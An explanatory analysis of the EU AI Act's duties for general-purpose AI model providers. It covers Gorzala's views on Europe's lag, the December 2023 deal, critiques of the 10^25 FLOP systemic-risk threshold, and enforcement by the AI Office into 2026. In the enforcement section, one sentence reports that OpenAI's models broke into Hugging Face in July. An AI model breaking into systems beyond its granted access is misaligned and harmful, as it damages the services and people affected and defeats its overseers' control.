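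The German AI Association, a member of the EAIF, issued its own position on 30 November. It represented more than 400 companies, including model developers and the more numerous firms that used their models. It agreed with the governments that the Act should focus on high-risk applications, and it also disliked a tier based on compute. But it wanted the Act to set minimum requirements for model developers, with both the requirements and the developers they covered clearly defined. It also supported the idea in the Commission's compromise that these developers should have to give information to downstream providers. This was less demanding than the October statement because it did not call for outside red-teaming or audits. On the main point in dispute, whether the law should require anything of model developers, the association was closer to the EAIF than to the governments.

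### Gorzala on why Europe lags

Gorzala made no known public comment on the joint paper. The programme of Universität Graz's *AI Governance Forum Graz* (2023) lists her as a speaker on the state of the AI Act six days after the paper came out, but there is no published record of what she said. She did address the governments' argument about competitiveness in an interview with Schrack Seconet, but that was after the December agreement, when the dispute was over.

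Asked whether regulation could hinder innovation in Europe, Gorzala replied that no major European companies had emerged in generative AI even without the AI Act. She said Europe had recognised the trend too late and invested too little, and many of its talented people had left for the United States. "Regulation is not the obstacle", she said. She called for support for startups, incentives for companies to locate in Europe and easier immigration for qualified workers.

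Her point about timing is sound on compliance costs. A law that is not yet in force cannot have imposed any, so they cannot explain the lag that industry groups described in 2023. The prospect of a law can still deter investors, but it seems to have had little effect here. Parliament adopted strict duties for foundation models in June 2023, and Aleph Alpha and Mistral both raised large sums that year, though some investors may have been betting that governments would soften the rules.

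Later reporting supports what she said about money. In January 2025, Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* described European capital markets and technology investment as far behind those of the United States, and judged that Mistral needed far more capital and commercial success to compete. The European AI Forum (EAIF) had made a similar point in an unsigned passage of its press statement of 10 December 2023, which said that AI innovation in Europe needed a solid legal framework, funding, talent and access to data.

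However, the three governments were mainly worried about the future. Even if regulation did not cause Europe's lag, new duties could make it harder to catch up, and a company with little capital has less to spend on compliance. Gorzala's argument about timing also does not cover laws already in force, such as the EU's data protection regulation, which Bitkom complained still caused legal uncertainty after five years.

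Her own side of the industry has since put more weight on the burden of regulation. In November 2025 the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) announced a study it had supported by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. The announcement, *Veröffentlichung der Studie “Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), took Europe's "bureaucratic overload" as a given and discussed how to reduce it without weakening fundamental rights. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop, which can show what companies find burdensome but not how much this slows their growth. The European AI Forum later wrote that Europe needed coherent and predictable regulation rather than more of it, and complained that startups had to deal with 27 national interpretations of the same law. Gorzala had expected the AI Act to bring developers significant relief by creating a single market with equal rules for everyone.

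Politicians now tend to ask for both better investment conditions and simpler regulation. Luxembourg's prime minister called for both, along with pension-fund reform, according to The Baltic Times' *Brussels Economic Forum 2026* (2026). Gorzala was probably right that investment and talent mattered more than the AI Act in 2023, but "not the obstacle" is too absolute, because regulation can be one of several obstacles.

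She also disagreed with much of the industry about where Europe should compete. She said it made no sense to try to build a European ChatGPT, and saw better chances in models that combine text and images, smaller models for particular industries such as finance or medicine, and open source. Mistral, whose main attraction was its open models, fits this strategy fairly well. The strategy also depends on the many firms that adapt models for particular industries, and these firms stood to lose most if model developers had no binding duty to inform them.

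## What did Gorzala make of the December agreement, and has the criticism of its compute threshold held up?

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023. It imposed binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of the most powerful models. France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding duties a few weeks earlier. Gorzala welcomed the agreement and praised its documentation duties, but she criticised the use of training compute to decide which models should face the heavier duties. Her criticism has partly held up. Compute is a poor measure of danger and has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, but a developer that stays below the threshold may still face the heavier duties.

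### The two tiers

The EU's internal market commissioner, Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, announced a "binding but balanced framework" for large AI models. The International Bar Association went through the duties in the final text:

- **All general-purpose models.** Providers must document the model for the AI Office, give information to downstream providers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.
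- **Models with systemic risk.** Providers must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The underlying legal test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The International Bar Association's analysis calls these definitions tautological. Without a numerical threshold, they would give a company little idea of whether its model met the test.

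Codes of practice, part of the self-regulation plan, remained in a supporting role. A provider can follow a code to show that it meets its duties, but the duties apply whether or not it follows the code. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Parliament had asked for 2 percent or €10 million, according to *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, a Stanford University analysis by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues published when the Act entered into force in August 2024.

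### Gorzala's reaction

In the European AI Forum's press statement of 10 December, Gorzala called it "a gratifying achievement" that the Act incorporated several of the forum's recommendations, but she did not name them. Daniel Abbou, the president, said the forum was "still critical of the separation" between general-purpose models and those with systemic risk.

Gorzala told Sifted that the provisions for smaller companies would "fortify and empower the European AI startup ecosystem". In Fortune, Meyer contrasted this with the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. The association warned that the Act would drive AI companies and talent out of Europe.

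Another startup lobby group, Allied for Startups, was less pleased. In *Startups concerned about last-minute requirements on GPAI models agreed in AI trilogues* (2023), it complained that the model duties would raise costs for companies with few resources, and called those on training data "unworkable for startups in practice". Gorzala was talking about measures such as regulatory sandboxes, so this does not directly contradict her. The model duties mainly burden startups that train their own general-purpose models, and few of those can afford a training run large enough to put them in the upper tier.

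In the interview with Schrack Seconet, Gorzala was asked whether two tiers of rules for models were a good solution. She said that people still knew "far too little" about the new models, partly because the science was young and partly because providers were not very transparent. She thought the Act dealt with this very well by requiring providers to document their models and pass on information. She criticized sorting models by FLOP because such a value is "easy to circumvent", but added that further implementing measures would follow. Unlike Abbou, she did not object to dividing models into tiers.

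### The deal and the October statement

| | October statement | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **What brings heavier duties?** | Keeping the model or its risk documentation secret | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
| **Who documents the model?** | All providers | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk |
| **Who must red-team?** | All providers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
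| **Outside testing before release** | All closed models | No general duty |
| **Regular independent audits** | All closed models | None |

Both texts give downstream providers a right to information and put the AI Office in charge. Parliament and Spain had proposed much the same, so the overlap does not prove that the EAIF influenced the deal. In its press statement, the EAIF said the model rules largely followed Spain's recent proposals.

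The Act's open-source exemption covers models released under a free licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Their providers do not have to write the technical documentation or inform downstream providers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Suppose the two equally capable models from the earlier example, A's published and B's secret, each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the Act, A has fewer duties than the October statement would have given it, because it does not have to red-team its model or document it for the authority. If each model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, A has the same duties as B, whereas the October statement would have exempted A from the heavier ones. The Act is therefore more lenient than the October statement on small open models and stricter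 on large ones, which fits the evidence on risk better. It is weaker on independent checks, because even B does not need outside testers.

### What the threshold counts

The European AI Forum and its co-signatories had argued against a compute threshold in October, writing that the number of operations has no influence on a model's risk and no correlation with its capabilities, except that the model may be large. They also expected that any fixed number would need constant updating and would let companies easily evade their responsibilities. Gorzala repeated only the point about evasion in her interview.

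The October statement also contains two technical errors. It associates FLOP with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, rather than GPUs. FLOP counts arithmetic operations on any chip, and developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar specialised chips. The statement also describes the unit as operations per second, which measures speed, while the threshold is a total number of operations. The main objections do not depend on either error.

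A common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the parameters.

One model in Meta's Llama 3 family has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63 percent of the threshold. Another, Llama 3.1 405B, has roughly 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list it among eight models that were above the threshold by the estimates of the time.

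### Capability and risk

The signatories went too far in denying any link between compute and capability. With the same methods and similar data, more compute usually produces a better model, which is why companies pay for it. The 2024 list also included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which were among the strongest models of their generation.

The link is much weaker across companies and over time, because better algorithms need fewer operations to achieve the same result. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable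 models. On LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training, and another participant replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's number. The disclosure shows that the margin is smaller than many people assumed, but not that the EU is missing frontier models, since a model slightly below 10^26 is still far above the EU threshold. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) had put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP. It also reported the argument of David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers and favour rich ones.

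Anthropic, one of the leading developers, considers compute an imperfect measure but has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The EU chose the same number in 2023.

The claim that compute does not measure risk is stronger. Risk also depends on what a model has learned, how well its safeguards work and who can obtain it. A small model trained on dangerous biological data may be a greater threat than a large one that writes advertising copy. A company that wastes half its compute on a bad method doubles its FLOP count without making the model more dangerous.

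Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had argued against self-regulation, thought the threshold was too high. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) wrote that models trained with 10^24 FLOP already posed safety and cybersecurity risks, and that GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard belonged in the upper tier. He wanted the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24, which would also have covered the 70-billion-parameter model in the calculation above. He also recommended banning the open release of high-performing models from about 10^23 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches that level after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. Such a model can run on a good laptop, and a ban at that level would have restricted a great deal of harmless research.

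Hacker and the EAIF disagreed about the remedy, but their criticisms are compatible. Any compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other.

The best argument for using compute anyway is that a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas it can only test a model's abilities once there is a model to test. The alternative in the October statement, whether a provider publishes its model, is just as easy to check but is an even weaker indicator of danger.

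Developers have not found a perfect substitute either. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considered limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, partly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

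### Is it easy to circumvent?

On paper, a developer could avoid the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross it at about 24 trillion tokens, so its developer could stop at 23 trillion and lose very little. A developer could also use a large model to generate synthetic training data for a small one and count only the small one's training. But under the Act's recitals, which explain the law, the compute used to produce synthetic data and to fine-tune the model also counts.

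More importantly, the threshold creates only a presumption, and the Act provides three ways to correct it:

- **Rebuttal.** A provider above the threshold can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.
- **Designation.** The Commission can put a model below the threshold in the upper tier. Bommasani and colleagues list some of the factors it may consider, including the training data, evaluation results and the number of business customers and registered users.
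- **Amendment.** The Commission can change the number or add other indicators by a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The Act gives improvements in algorithms as one reason for doing so.

These powers address much of Gorzala's objection, and she seems to have expected something like them, judging by her remark about further measures. A developer that stops at 23 trillion tokens avoids automatic classification, but the Commission can still designate its model. The developer may gain time, since the Commission first has to learn what the model can do. There is no well-known case of a company training a model less to escape the EU's upper tier. Anthropic says the Claude models that fell below 10^26 did so because its training had become more efficient.

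The International Bar Association's analysis warned, however, that the Commission could conduct "a real industrial policy" by deciding which models count as systemic. The more the Commission relies on judgement instead of the compute threshold, the harder it is for a company to predict its duties. This reduces legal certainty, which was one of the main things the EAIF had welcomed in the deal.

### From the agreement to enforcement

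The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Guidelines published by the Commission the month before expanded the use of compute thresholds. As a rough test, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The recruitment firm can therefore normally fine-tune its rented model below that limit without becoming a model provider.

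The code of practice, also finished in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, providers of models with systemic risk should bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, so the voluntary code restores some of the outside testing in the October statement. Vagueness remains a problem. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on one commitment, about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk.

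The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act but leaves unchanged the articles that contain the threshold and the model providers' duties. It removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by a formal act, and according to its recitals, following a code creates no presumption of conformity. There is no sign that the Commission has used its own power to change the threshold.

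The amendments also postponed until December 2027 the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. A company that supplies a language model therefore has enforceable duties under the Act, while a firm that uses the model to rank job applicants does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. France, Germany and Italy had wanted the reverse, with the Act regulating uses of models rather than the models themselves.

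Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office has also opened a channel for complaints from downstream providers, so the recruitment firm can now report a supplier that withholds information, and the supplier risks a fine.

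The AI Office may struggle to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to be more active.

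### Transparency for whom?

Gorzala praised the documentation duties because, she said, transparency would "enable us to better understand how these models work" and show where to reduce their risks. The Stanford paper *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements for model developers in the Act and classes 87 percent of them, or about 27, as disclosures. Only one of these, the summary of training content, requires developers to disclose anything to the public.

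Nearly all the other information goes to authorities or downstream providers. Parliament's 2023 position had put more emphasis on informing the public. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that the Act gives outside researchers no right of access to models, although the EU's Digital Services Act gives them such a right for online platforms. Two days after the deal, Hacker had asked for a right of access to models so that academics could verify companies' test results.

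Whether Gorzala's prediction comes true therefore depends on whom she meant by "us". The AI Office can learn a good deal about how companies build and test their models and use this to decide which risks need attention. She had also described the lack of knowledge as partly a scientific problem, which the Act does less to solve. Scientists do not have access to the confidential documents, and even complete documents would not explain a model's inner workings, which its developers only partly understand. The recruitment firm mainly needs to know about its own supplier, so confidential documents may be enough. A university researcher who wants to compare models from several companies can demand little more than their training summaries.
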